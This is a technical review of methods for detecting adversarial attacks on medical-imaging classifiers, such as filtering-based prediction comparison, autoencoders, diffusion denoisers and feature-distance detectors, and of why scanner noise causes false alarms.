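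The same filter has very different effects before and after windowing. Suppose a scan covers 4,096 Hounsfield units and the model uses a soft-tissue window 400 units wide. Rounding the full scan to 4 bits gives steps of 273 units, so blood, muscle and liver can all end up with the same value. Rounding the windowed image to 4 bits gives steps of 27 units. The size of a perturbation budget in Hounsfield units also depends on windowing, since 2/255 is about 32 units of the full scan but only 3 units of the windowed image.

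Windowing and shrinking can also act as filters. Windowing removes a change to a pixel if the pixel's value lies outside the window both before and after the change. If the software shrinks an image tenfold in each direction by averaging, an altered pixel is only one of the hundred averaged to make a new pixel. A 3×3 median filter covers 30×30 pixels of the original scan if it is applied after this shrinking, but only 3×3, less than one pixel of the final image, if it is applied before.

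The filter should work on the image that goes into the model, so that the published settings keep their meaning. If the software keeps more than 8 bits of precision in that image, a perturbation smaller than 1/255 can survive, and even rounding to 8 bits is a useful mild filter. Liang and colleagues' entropy cutoffs would then need adjusting, because the entropy of a 12-bit image can reach 12, compared with 8 for an 8-bit image.

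### Trained autoencoders

One half of an autoencoder turns the image into an internal representation, and the other half rebuilds the image from it. The network is trained on clean images, so it reproduces the structures found in them better than it reproduces anything else. For CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen also added random noise to the inputs during training so that their network, MagNet, learned to remove it.

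Besides comparing predictions, MagNet flags an image if the pixels of the rebuilt version differ too much from those of the original. To keep the prediction test sensitive when the model is nearly certain, Meng and Chen divide the logits by a "temperature" of 10 or 40 before applying softmax. In the earlier example, where the margin shrinks from 12 to 8, a temperature of 10 makes the drop in probability visible, from 77% to 69%.

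On CIFAR-10, MagNet either flagged or correctly classified more than 90% of the images in six out of ten attacks, and at least 76% in all ten. These figures include images on which the attack had failed to fool the classifier. MagNet also lowered accuracy on clean images from 90.6% to 86.8%, counting false alarms as errors. It handled medium-confidence Carlini–Wagner attacks less well than weaker or stronger ones, because they were too strong for the autoencoder to undo but too weak for the pixel comparison to detect.

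Medical autoencoders have mostly been used to repair images. Ashraf and colleagues trained one for models that detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. PGD attacks lowered the models' accuracy by up to 67% and the autoencoder raised it by up to 16%, so much of the damage probably remained. In *Adversarial Defense for Medical Images*, Tsai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. They tested it on images of skin, tissue samples, retinas and chests in which an attacker had altered very few pixels. They measured image quality, which is weak evidence of whether the diagnosis changed back, and they warn that the method may not work against PGD. A trained filter learns to remove the kind of noise in its training data, but a median filter removes isolated pixels without training.

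### Added noise and diffusion models

Adding random noise masks the perturbation with larger random changes but removes nothing. Meng and Chen considered noise a crude filter because it disturbs clean and attacked images alike. However, it is still used, for example by Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, who add noise to radiological images in their detector.

Adding noise can also make an attack harder to detect. *Secure yet fragile* describes attacks on CLIP, a type of model that matches images with text. The model's internal representation of an attacked image can be unusually stable under small random noise, so a check that flags only large changes would rate the image as especially safe.

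A diffusion denoiser first adds noise and then removes it. After $\tau$ noising steps, the image $x_0$ has become

$$x_\tau = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_\tau}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_\tau$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the steps accumulate. A network trained on clean images then works backwards, removing a little noise at a time. It replaces the lost detail with detail that is typical of its training images.

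The number of steps sets how much noise the filter adds. With the noise schedule in Karami, Nemati and colleagues (2025), *MedFedPure*, 10 steps add noise of about 0.04 on an intensity scale from 0 to 1, roughly three times the perturbation budget in their medical test. After 100 steps, the noise is about 0.32, which hides the perturbation but also much of the anatomy. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, argue that equal noise everywhere damages normal pixels enough to cause wrong predictions, so they add strong noise only where the model focuses and weak noise elsewhere. Rebuilding the detail carries a further risk in medicine. As *Image-conditioned latent rectified flow models for 3D medical anomaly localisation* describes, a network trained only on healthy scans can turn a diseased scan into a healthy-looking one.

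Karami and colleagues used diffusion to clean brain MRI scans for classification as "tumour" or "healthy". A separate autoencoder flags scans that it reconstructs poorly, and only those go through the diffusion model. This saves time and avoids damaging most clean scans. Under PGD attack with a budget of 0.015 (about 4/255), accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 49.5% for an earlier defence without this cleaning stage. On clean scans, accuracy was 97.7%, compared with 98.3% for the earlier defence.

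It is unclear how much of that gain came from the denoiser. The system flags the 18% of scans with the largest reconstruction errors. Cleaning 18% of attacked scans can raise accuracy by at most 18 percentage points, less than half the reported difference. Taken literally, the rule would also flag 18% of scans when none had been attacked. The paper doesn't report a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

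Diffusion denoisers can rebuild plausible texture where a fixed filter only blurs. The medical studies do not show that this makes the check more accurate, because they measure whether denoising restores the correct diagnosis, not whether the predictions on the original and filtered images disagree. A median filter needs no training and runs almost instantly, while a diffusion model must be trained on suitable scans and usually runs many times per image. Karami and colleagues say that it must become faster before it can work in real time.

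Diffusion models are unreliable even as repair tools. *NADD* (January 2026), which presents a faster diffusion method, reports a record accuracy of 44.2% on attacked ImageNet photographs. Some of the protection comes from random noise. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an evaluation in which accuracy under attack fell to 16.8% once the randomness was controlled.

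### Two attacks on thyroid ultrasound

Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, tested a fixed filter on attacks designed for ultrasound images. They shrank the images to 256×256 pixels, then applied a Gaussian blur with $\sigma$ = 1 followed by a 3×3 median filter. Their model outlines thyroid nodules, and they scored it with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when the model's outline matches the radiologist's perfectly and 0 when the two do not overlap.

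One attack strengthened the speckle near the nodule's edge. Speckle is the grainy pattern that interfering echoes produce in ultrasound. The other attack shifted wave patterns of medium fineness across the image. Both could make larger changes than the usual limits allow, up to 27% of the intensity range for speckle and 9% for the wave patterns.

| Images | Dice, no filter | Dice, filtered |
|---|---|---|
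| Clean | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Speckle attack | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Wave-pattern attack | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The blur filter recovered about a third of the performance lost to the speckle attack, but its gain against the wave-pattern attack was not statistically significant. The second result fits the formula for blur. The wave-pattern attack targeted a band of patterns that could start as low as 5 waves across the image and end as high as 102. The blur leaves about 99% of the contrast at 5 waves and only 4% at 102, so the coarser part of the attack passes through. *NAPPure* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that a standard diffusion denoiser would do better. Such denoisers are designed for attacks that add something to the image, whereas the speckle attack multiplies pixel values and the wave-pattern attack changes wave patterns.

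But the study does not establish that the filter fails against the wave-pattern attack. It used only 31 nodules, and Dietrich and McShannon calculate that it had less than a 5% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they observed. The attack had also done less harm, so there was less for the filter to undo.

The results on clean scans matter just as much for the check. Filtering hardly changed the average Dice score, but it did change the outlines, which covered more of the true nodule (81% instead of 76%) and also more healthy tissue. Comparing the outlines before and after filtering would therefore show disagreement even on scans that nobody had tampered with.

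## How well does the comparison detect attacks on medical images?

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska ran the most complete test of the check on medical images, using random noise as the filter. On average, the check flagged 94.8% of attacked images and 3.0% of clean ones, a better result than Xu and colleagues got on everyday photographs. But the attacks on the medical images were probably easy to undo. When Kalita and Singh ran stronger attacks on photographs, a weaker noise filter often did worse than guessing.

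### Random noise as the filter

The medical test used three public datasets: chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia, brain MRI scans with and without a tumour, and retinal photographs with and without disease. For each dataset, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska adapted three networks already trained on everyday photographs: two convolutional networks (ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3) and a vision transformer (ViT-B16). Each model had a single sigmoid output. Accuracy on clean images was 99% for MRI, 91% to 94% for X-rays and 89% to 91% for retinal photographs.

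The model made one prediction on the image as received and eight on copies, each with freshly drawn noise. The disagreement score was the median change in the sigmoid output, so one unusual draw of noise could not determine the result. An image counted as tampered if its score exceeded two standard deviations of the changes that noise caused on clean images.

The noise has to mask the perturbation without hiding the anatomy. In one example, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.03 on an intensity scale from 0 to 1, and the FGSM perturbation had a size of 0.01. On a similarity index where 1 means identical, the X-ray with noise scored 0.84 against the original X-ray, while the perturbation with noise scored only 0.14 against the original perturbation.

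The table gives the detection rate and then the false alarm rate for each model, averaged over FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool.

| Model | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 99.1% / 2.5% | 97.9% / 2.2% | 93.0% / 4.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3% / 3.7% | 98.1% / 1.8% | 93.7% / 4.4% |
| ViT-B16 | 92.2% / 4.0% | 94.1% / 2.2% | 89.0% / 2.3% |

The type of attack made little difference on average. The check caught 93.1% of FGSM attacks and between 95.1% and 95.6% of the others. Detection rates varied more across the 36 individual combinations, from 81.7% for FGSM on retinal photographs to 99.8% for DeepFool on MRI, both with ResNet50V2. The paper's abstract gives 99.8% as the method's best accuracy.

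The false alarm rate is less informative than the detection rate because it depends mostly on the choice of threshold. If the changes on clean images were normally distributed, about 5% would be more than two standard deviations from the average.

Retinal photographs gave the lowest detection rate for every model. The best standard deviation for the added noise was also lower for the retinal models, at 0.02 or 0.03, than for the three X-ray models, at 0.05. Stronger noise may have changed the predictions on clean retinal photographs too much.

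### Choosing the noise strength

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska tried noise strengths from 0.01 to 0.05 in steps of 0.01. They seem to have picked the best strength using the same test images they report results on, since the paper describes no separate tuning set. This usually makes a method look better than it is. Here the effect should be small, because they chose among only five strengths and each test set had hundreds of images.

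A bigger advantage is that the researchers could match the noise to the attack. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and noise of 0.01 was best against it on every model. Detecting the other three attacks required noise of 0.02 to 0.05. The main results appear to use these matched strengths. With ResNet50V2 on chest X-rays, for example, the false alarm rate was about 3% in the tests of FGSM, BIM and PGD but 1% in the test of DeepFool. The clean images must have been nearly the same, so the noise probably differed.

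A hospital would have to choose one filter strength without knowing which attack to expect, or run several and accept more false alarms. The paper recommends 0.03 as the best general setting, but it is unclear how much worse detection would be at that setting.

### Which images counted

The main results leave out images that the model misclassified before the attack and attacks that failed to change the predicted class. BIM and PGD changed 93% to 100% of predictions, so the results leave out few of those attacks. FGSM changed only 71%, and DeepFool changed 63% on the models based on InceptionV3.

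Xu and colleagues left out failed attacks, which is common. This is reasonable if the aim is to prevent wrong diagnoses, because a failed attack doesn't change the diagnosis. But a hospital would also want to know that someone had been altering its scans, even if the attacks failed.

The researchers ran another test on chest X-rays, this time including the failed attacks. They used the ResNet50V2 model and a threshold set by hand. They grouped the images by how far the model's output on the clean image was from the correct answer, which is 0 for healthy and 1 for diseased. The figures for each group in this table are calculated from the paper's running totals.

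| Distance from the correct answer | Images | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 429 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 128 | 80% | 7% |
| Above 0.5 (misclassified) | 67 | 22% | 2% |
| All | 624 | 86.1% | 3.0% |

The overall detection rate of 86.1% is well below the 99.1% in the main results, but it probably understates how well the comparison detects attacks. The model already misclassified 67 of the images before the attack. An attack that stops once the prediction is wrong doesn't need to change these images, so many of them may contain little or no tampering to detect. Excluding all 67 raises the detection rate to 93.8%, even with the failed attacks still included.

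The results are more worrying for the middle group, where the model leaned towards the right answer without being sure. The check missed 20% of attacks on these images, compared with 2% on the confident ones, and raised almost four times as many false alarms. Both problems arise because the model's output starts near 0.5. An attack needs to move it only slightly, so undoing the attack also moves it only slightly, and noise alone can move the output for a clean image by a similar amount.

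These borderline images are also attractive targets, like the borderline moles in the insurance fraud that Finlayson and colleagues imagined.

### Attacks that stopped early

The attacks in this study stopped as soon as the predicted class changed. This probably left many images just on the wrong side of the decision boundary, where a little noise can push them back.

Suppose a model gives a healthy scan a logit of −3, which is a 5% probability of disease. An attack that stops early might leave the logit at 0.5 (62%). A full-length attack might continue to 9 (99.99%). Now suppose that noise undoes 40% of the attack in both cases:

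- After the short attack, the logit falls from 0.5 to −0.9 and the probability from 62% to 29%. The disagreement score is 0.33.
- After the full-length attack, the logit falls from 9 to 4.2 and the probability from 99.99% to 98.5%. The disagreement score is 0.015.

After the full-length attack, noise moves the logit more than three times as far, but the score is over twenty times smaller. A score based on logits, like the one Roth and colleagues use, would avoid this part of the problem.

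DeepFool is designed to stop early, so the 95.4% average detection rate against it is a fair result. But an attacker using PGD has no reason to stop at 62% confidence when a few more steps would make the false diagnosis look certain, as in Finlayson and colleagues' attacks on medical models.

Medical models can react sharply to small changes, so a single attack step may have carried some of the study's images well past the decision boundary. The perturbations were small, from 0.001 to 0.01, or roughly 0.3 to 2.6 grey levels out of 255.

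### Full-length attacks on photographs

Kalita and Singh ran PGD for all ten steps, even if the predicted class changed earlier. They attacked 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, using 500 images in each of 42 runs. They used the same six mild filters as in their tests on clean images, including one that adds noise. The table gives the AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones at three perturbation budgets.

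| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six filters | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Share of the six filters that caused a flip | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Noise alone | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

With all six filters, the check was useful at every budget but got worse as the attacks grew stronger. With noise alone, it was barely better than chance at 2/255 and far worse than chance at the larger budgets. An AUROC of 0.06 means that noise changed the prediction less on the attacked image than on the clean one in about 94% of pairs, so any threshold would have flagged mostly clean images.

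A detection rate is not directly comparable with an AUROC, but the medical result implies an AUROC of at least about 0.92. The detection rate was 94.8% at a false alarm rate of 3.0%, and lowering the threshold cannot reduce it, so the area under the curve is at least 0.97 × 0.948. Noise alone therefore did better on the medical images than all six filters did on the photographs.

The six filters also detected misdiagnoses well. On a mix of clean images and images attacked at 2/255, they separated wrong predictions from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.32 for the model's confidence.

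### Noise strength against attack strength

Two differences between the studies could explain most of the gap, and the first is the stopping rule. The full-length attacks made the networks very confident in the wrong class, and noise can barely change such a prediction. A larger budget lets the attack push the logits further, so this effect should grow with the budget, and the AUROC did fall as the budget grew.

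The other is how strong the noise was relative to the perturbation. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska used noise of 0.02 to 0.05 against FGSM, BIM and PGD perturbations of at most 0.01, so the noise was at least twice as large. Kalita and Singh used noise of 0.01, which was about 1.3 times the perturbation budget at 2/255, 0.6 times at 4/255 and 0.3 times at 8/255.

The ratio matters because the effect of one pixel in a real network depends on the values of the others. Large enough noise can therefore change the weights that the attacker relied on, but weak noise leaves them almost unchanged. If a network added up its pixels with fixed weights, random noise would mostly cancel out and the whole effect of the attack would remain.

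Stronger noise can also change the predictions on clean images, and Kalita and Singh found that even weak noise can do so. Noise of 0.01 flipped 6% of predictions on CIFAR-10 photographs for networks that reused pretrained features, and 22% on retinal scans. Those scans were tiny, and the models classified just over 60% of them correctly. The more accurate models in the medical study tolerated several times as much noise with few false alarms, so the amount of noise a hospital can use will depend on its model.

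These explanations are plausible, but nobody seems to have tested them separately. The studies also differ in their images, networks and scores. A direct test would run full-length PGD on the medical models and repeat the check at each noise strength. Until then, the 94.8% is best read as the detection rate for small attacks that stop once they succeed.

Xu and colleagues also advise against using a single filter as a defence because an attacker may be able to exploit it, so they combine several filters. The medical study used only noise.

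### Feature squeezing on medical images

Hardly any studies seem to have directly tested Xu and colleagues' original method, which uses rounding and smoothing as the filters, on medical images. Its performance on scans has to be estimated from results on photographs, and those results depend heavily on the size of the attack.

Mu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Adversarial Example Detection Algorithm Based on High-Level Feature Differences*, tested feature squeezing on ImageNet photographs. They attacked a ResNet-50, the network used in many of the medical models in these studies. They applied three filters and set the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate. Half the test images were clean and half were attacked, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

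| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 53.8% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| BIM with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 52.2% | 48.6% | 47.7% |
| SINI-FGSM, designed to transfer between models | 69.8% | 52.0% | 49.3% |
| AutoAttack, a combination of attacks | 59.5% | 52.3% | 48.7% |

With a false alarm rate of 5%, these accuracies mean that feature squeezing caught between 9% and 45% of attacks at 4/255, depending on the type. At 16/255, it caught at most 5%, so it flagged attacked images no more often than clean ones.

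Xu and colleagues reported a higher detection rate of 86% for ImageNet, but their attacks were smaller. Their BIM attack changed pixels by about one grey level, and the check caught 64% of its successful attempts. Mu and colleagues caught about 13% of BIM attacks at four grey levels and 5% at sixteen. The networks were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they are consistent with the explanation that the filters cannot undo larger perturbations.

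The flip rule of Liang and colleagues followed the same pattern, with an accuracy against BIM of 67% at 4/255 and 48% at 16/255.

This helps with medical images only if attackers keep their changes small. Ma and colleagues fooled medical models with changes of less than one grey level, but attackers don't have to use the smallest change that works. A change of five grey levels is still hard to see, and on photographs an attack of about that size got past feature squeezing most of the time.

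### Detectors that read the network's features

The check compares predictions, which are a network's final output. Before making a prediction, the network turns the image into a long list of numbers called features, usually taken from its second-to-last layer. Several research teams have looked for attacks in these features instead. Most of their detectors run the network only once per image, because they compare the image's features with those of known clean images rather than with those of a filtered copy.

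A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(f(x) - \mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x) - \mu)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$, $\mu$ is their average over clean images, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary, individually and together. A difference counts for more if clean images rarely differ in that way.

Ma and colleagues were among the first to try feature-based detection on medical images, using their models for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin lesions. One detector, which estimated how densely the clean training images of the predicted class were packed around the image being tested, had an AUROC above 0.99 for all four attacks on all three kinds of image. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached at least 0.98 using the features directly. A method based on distances to the nearest neighbours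 was less reliable, with an AUROC for FGSM of 0.65 on skin images and 0.78 on X-rays.

Attacks on medical images may stand out because the network responds to a small part of a typical scan, whereas an attack creates activity in regions unrelated to the lesion. A photograph already activates large parts of the network, so the extra activity is less noticeable.

One limitation of these results is that the detectors were trained on the same types of attack they were tested on. Ma and colleagues also trained detectors on one attack and tested them on the others, and every AUROC was 1.00. But the training and test attacks in that experiment were made from the same images, so it is weak evidence of how well the detectors would work on images from new patients.

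Li and Zhu, in *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Medical Images*, built a detector without using attack examples. They fitted a normal distribution to the features of clean chest X-rays and flagged any image to which the distribution assigned a very low probability. This ranks images in the same order as their Mahalanobis distance from a single average for all images. They set the threshold so that 95% of the clean training images passed. The diagnostic model was a DenseNet-121 that reported 14 findings, so this is one of the few tests on a model with many outputs.

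The reported F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged images that are attacks, was 0.936 for FGSM and 0.975 for PGD and two other multi-step attacks. These were white-box attacks with a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255, and the test used 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the clean images, it caught about 92% of the FGSM attacks and practically all of the others.

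In the black-box test, the attacker computed the perturbations on a different network, with a budget of 0.05. The F1 score for PGD fell to 0.903, or a detection rate of about 86% under the same assumption. Li and Zhu explain that a multi-step attack maximises the disturbance in the network it was computed on, and less of it carries over to the hospital's network.

Smaller attacks are harder to find this way. Li, Pan and Zhu (2020), in *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?*, used a similar method on cross-sectional scans of the retina, with a separate group of normal distributions for each diagnosis. With a PGD budget of only 0.005 (1.3/255), the average area under the precision–recall curve was 0.85 on an ordinarily trained model. The maximum is again 1, but guessing would score about 0.47 because 885 of the 1,885 test images were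 successful attacks.

The same detector scored 0.97 on a diagnostic model trained on attacked images. Without the detector, only 136 of 1,000 attacks on that model succeeded. A hospital that buys its software may not be able to change the model in this way.

Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, tested detectors on lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI. Some detectors were networks trained to recognise attacked images, and others were simpler classifiers trained on features from a network other than the diagnostic model. The training examples were generated with BIM. On PGD attacks with a perturbation limit of 0.004 (about 1/255), the best detector overall correctly classified 100% of the CT and mammogram images and 90% of the MRI images. The weakest correctly classified 67% of the mammograms, where guessing would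 give 50%.

Detection improved with larger perturbations, and Joel and colleagues point out that the small ones that escape detection also do less damage. This is only partly reassuring, because the PGD attack at 0.004 did the most harm on MRI, where the two detector networks were also worst at finding it. It cut the diagnostic model's accuracy on MRI from 92% to 8%, and one of the detector networks still classified only 81% of the images correctly.

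Detectors trained on attacks can also depend on details that have little to do with the attack. Mu and colleagues tested a detector that checked for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels, and it classified 98% of photographs correctly. When they added slight noise to the photographs before attacking them, its accuracy dropped to about 50%. The accuracy of their own detector, which used features from deep inside the network, changed by less than one percentage point.

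The check can also detect attacks better by comparing features instead of predictions. Kalita and Singh applied the same six filters as before, but measured how far the features moved, which they call embedding drift, instead of how much the prediction changed. Embedding drift had an AUROC of 0.91 at 2/255, 0.94 at 4/255 and 0.89 at 8/255, compared with 0.83, 0.80 and 0.73 for the change in prediction. The Mahalanobis distance, which uses no filters, scored 0.72, 0.80 and 0.88, so it was worse than the change in prediction at detecting the smallest attacks and better at detecting the largest.

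Embedding drift probably does better because the features come before the softmax or sigmoid function, so they can still change after the predicted probability levels off near 0 or 1.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, by contrast, found that the Mahalanobis distance was less accurate than the noise check for every model and raised more false alarms. Their stopping rule may have favoured the noise check here too. An attack that stops early should disturb the features less, so it is harder to detect by distance but easy to reverse with noise. Kalita and Singh's results fit this explanation, since the Mahalanobis distance detected stronger attacks better, while the comparison of predictions detected them less well.

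Embedding drift needs no examples of attacks, and with these six filters it takes the same seven passes through the network as comparing the predictions. But it needs access to the features, so a hospital could use it only if the vendor's software made them available. Kalita and Singh attacked only networks for everyday photographs, so its performance on medical scans is unknown.

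## Why do scanner noise and scanner differences set off false alarms?

In nearly all of these tests, researchers chose the threshold and counted false alarms on clean images from the same collection. Images from a hospital vary more because it runs several scanners, adjusts the settings for each patient and replaces its machines every few years. When a scan is noisier than the calibration images, filtering changes it more, and its disagreement score can cross the threshold even without tampering.

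No published study seems to have set the threshold on one scanner and counted the check's false alarms on another. The evidence is indirect and comes from the physics of noise, experiments on artificially degraded images, and studies of how diagnostic models respond to different scanners.

### Where the noise comes from

An X-ray detector counts photons, and the count varies by chance. If a detector element receives $I$ photons on average, the count typically varies by about $\sqrt{I}$, a relative error of $1/\sqrt{I}$. That is 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100.

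A CT scanner takes many such measurements from different angles. Each one gives the attenuation $p = -\ln(I/I_0)$ along a path through the body, where $I_0$ is the number of photons that enter. The random error in $p$ is approximately

$$\sigma_p \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{I}} = \frac{e^{p/2}}{\sqrt{I_0}}$$

Cutting the dose to a tenth therefore makes the noise about 3.2 times as large. Noise also rises steeply with the amount of tissue the X-rays pass through, so scans of larger patients are noisier at the same dose. In *Task-Based CT Protocol Optimization Using Reinforcement Learning and Virtual Imaging Trials* (2026), cutting the tube current to a sixth made lesions in simulated scans 60% less detectable. The formula predicts a 59% drop, because the noise rises by a factor of $\sqrt{6}$ while the lesion's contrast stays the same.

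Kristof, Eulig and Kachelrieß (2025) explain in *Noise-augmented deep denoising* that CT noise is also correlated between neighbouring pixels. In the shoulders, where X-rays passing from side to side cross the most bone and tissue, the noise forms sideways streaks that can look like anatomy.

The reconstruction kernel, a setting in the software that builds the CT image, also affects noise. A sharp kernel brings out fine detail but amplifies noise, while a smooth one suppresses both. A hospital can apply both kernels to the same raw measurements, so one scan can produce two images with very different noise.

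The noise in other types of scan has different causes:

- In MRI, most of it comes from random electrical fluctuations in the patient's body and the receiver coils. A stronger magnet gives a stronger signal, so a 1.5-tesla scanner usually produces noisier images than a 3-tesla one at the same settings.
- In ultrasound, it is mostly speckle, which is stronger where the tissue is brighter.
- Optical coherence tomography (OCT), which makes cross-sectional images of the retina with light, has speckle too. Many machines reduce it by averaging repeated scans, and the amount of averaging varies.

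### From a noisy scan to a false alarm

Suppose the filter replaces each pixel with the average of a 3×3 window, and the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. Averaging nine values cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a third. The noise removed from each pixel has a standard deviation about 94% as large as that of the original noise. If the calibration scans had noise of 10 Hounsfield units, filtering typically shifted their pixels by about 9 units. On a scanner with noise of 20 units, filtering typically shifts pixels by about 19.

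Most of this shift cancels out inside the model, as random changes tend to do, but what remains grows with the noise. If the typical change in the model's output also doubled, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's threshold of two standard deviations would be only one standard deviation on the noisier scanner. With normally distributed changes, the false alarm rate would rise from about 5% to 32%. Even a 50% increase in the typical change would raise it to 18%.

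These figures are illustrative, and the real effect depends on the filter. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's filter adds noise instead of removing it, so it changes noisy and quiet scans by about the same amount. It should therefore be less vulnerable to this problem, though not immune. If scanner noise makes the model less sure of its diagnosis, the prediction moves closer to the borderline, where their check raised more false alarms.

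Neighbouring pixels in a CT streak share much of the same noise, so averaging them removes less of it. The streak may survive in both the original and the filtered copy, which would keep the disagreement score low. A trained denoiser could instead raise the score. In Kristof and colleagues' tests at a tenth of the normal dose, standard denoising networks often left behind light or dark structures that the noise had created. If a denoiser removed the surrounding noise but kept such a structure, the filtered copy might look more like a scan with a lesion than the original did.

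An average false alarm rate can also hide differences between machines. The retinal photographs in Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's test came from three different cameras, but the paper gives only combined results. If each camera took a third of the images, an overall rate of 4% could mean 1% on two of them and 10% on the third.

### How little noise it takes

Kalita and Singh measured how often each of their mild filters changed the predicted class on clean images. The table gives the average rate across four convolutional networks that reused features learned from everyday photographs. It leaves out their sixth filter, JPEG compression.

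| Filter | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | STL-10 (larger photographs) | Intel-Scene (landscapes and streets) | OCTMNIST (retinal OCT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 6.1% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 21.9% |
| Slight blur | 9.1% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 14.9% |
| Brightness up 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Contrast up 10% | 2.5% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| Rotation by 2° | 9.8% | 3.6% | 5.2% | 0.0% |

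The noise was faint, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 grey levels out of 255. (The zero for rotation is an artefact, because turning such a small image by 2° moves no pixel far enough to change its place in the grid.)

This experiment added noise to a clean image, whereas a detector filters noise out of a noisy one. If the filter removed exactly the added noise, the detector would compare the same two predictions as the experiment, and the flip rule would flag 21.9% of these untampered retinal scans. A real filter would remove only some of the noise, and it would also remove some anatomical detail. Blurring flipped 14.9% of predictions on retinal scans with no added noise, which suggests that losing this detail matters too.

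On the retinal scans, brightening the images changed the pixel values about three times as much as adding noise did, measured as the overall distance between the original and altered images, but flipped only a sixth as many predictions. The size of the change therefore does not explain these results. The models seem much less sensitive to an even change across the whole image than to changes from pixel to pixel, which are the kind that most filters make.

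The false alarm rate of 22% is not a reliable estimate for an eye clinic, because the scans were tiny and the networks, with accuracies of 62% to 65%, made many borderline predictions.

But higher accuracy alone may not solve the problem. When Kalita and Singh retrained all the layers of two of the networks on retinal scans, accuracy rose to about 74%, but the flip rate averaged over all six filters also rose, from 9% to 12% for one network and from 8% to 19% for the other. A third network, which they trained from scratch on retinal scans, was 75% accurate and had a flip rate of only 5%. The flip rate therefore has to be measured on the model that the hospital uses.

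### When the alarm is right about the reading

Noise can change the diagnosis as well as the disagreement score. Kalita and Singh tested whether disagreement could separate wrong predictions from correct ones. They ran 14 networks on CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of photographs with 19 kinds of artificial degradation, each at five levels of severity.

Across all 19 kinds, disagreement over the six filters did about as well as the model's confidence, with an AUROC of 0.828 compared with 0.835, but the results differed a lot between kinds. Disagreement beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11 on the four kinds of noise and did about 0.04 worse on blurred images. Blur was the best single filter for noisy images and beat the margin by even more.

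Noise probably sets off false alarms because it makes the model overconfident. On noisy photographs, the networks' average confidence was 38 percentage points higher than their accuracy, so a large margin was weak evidence that a prediction was correct. Blurring removes some of the noise, and if the prediction then changes, it probably depended on the noise rather than on what was in the picture.

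Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, found a similar pattern with a different filter. They trained an autoencoder to copy images in a way that preserved the classifier's predictions, then scored each image by how much the predictions on the original and the copy still differed. On photographs from the same degraded set, the average score was 2.9 to 5.9 times as high when the degradation had made a correct prediction wrong as when it had left the prediction unchanged.

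An alarm on a noisy, untampered scan can therefore correctly signal that the software's reading is unreliable, even though it is a false alarm for tampering. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that a model's weakness to attacks and its errors on randomly corrupted images have the same underlying cause. If they are right, a score that responds to attacks will often respond to errors caused by noise too, so these false alarms may be hard to avoid.

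But disagreement is a reliable warning only if the kind of degradation is known. Kalita and Singh also trained a simple model to predict errors from both confidence and disagreement. The table shows how much including disagreement improved the model's AUROC on noisy photographs, for each set of training images.

| Training images | Gain on noisy photographs |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | +0.13 |
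| Other degradations, including other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
| Clean images only | +0.009 |
| Other degradations, but no noise | +0.002 |

The gain almost vanished when the training images contained no noise. When training used other degradations and testing used blurred photographs, including disagreement made the predictions worse by 0.046. A blur filter needs no training, but choosing it requires knowing that the scans are noisy. If the scans are already blurred, for instance because the patient moved, more blurring may reveal little.

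### Images from an unfamiliar source

A new scanner's images can differ from the calibration set in more ways than noise. Kalita and Singh also showed two other sets of clean images to networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. One set contained house numbers, and the other contained kinds of object the networks had not learned. Disagreement separated both sets from familiar photographs with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.83 for photographs under a PGD attack of 2/255.

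A chest X-ray from another scanner is much closer to the training data than a house number is to a picture of a frog, so the effect should be smaller in a hospital. But the score alone doesn't show whether an image is unfamiliar or has been attacked.

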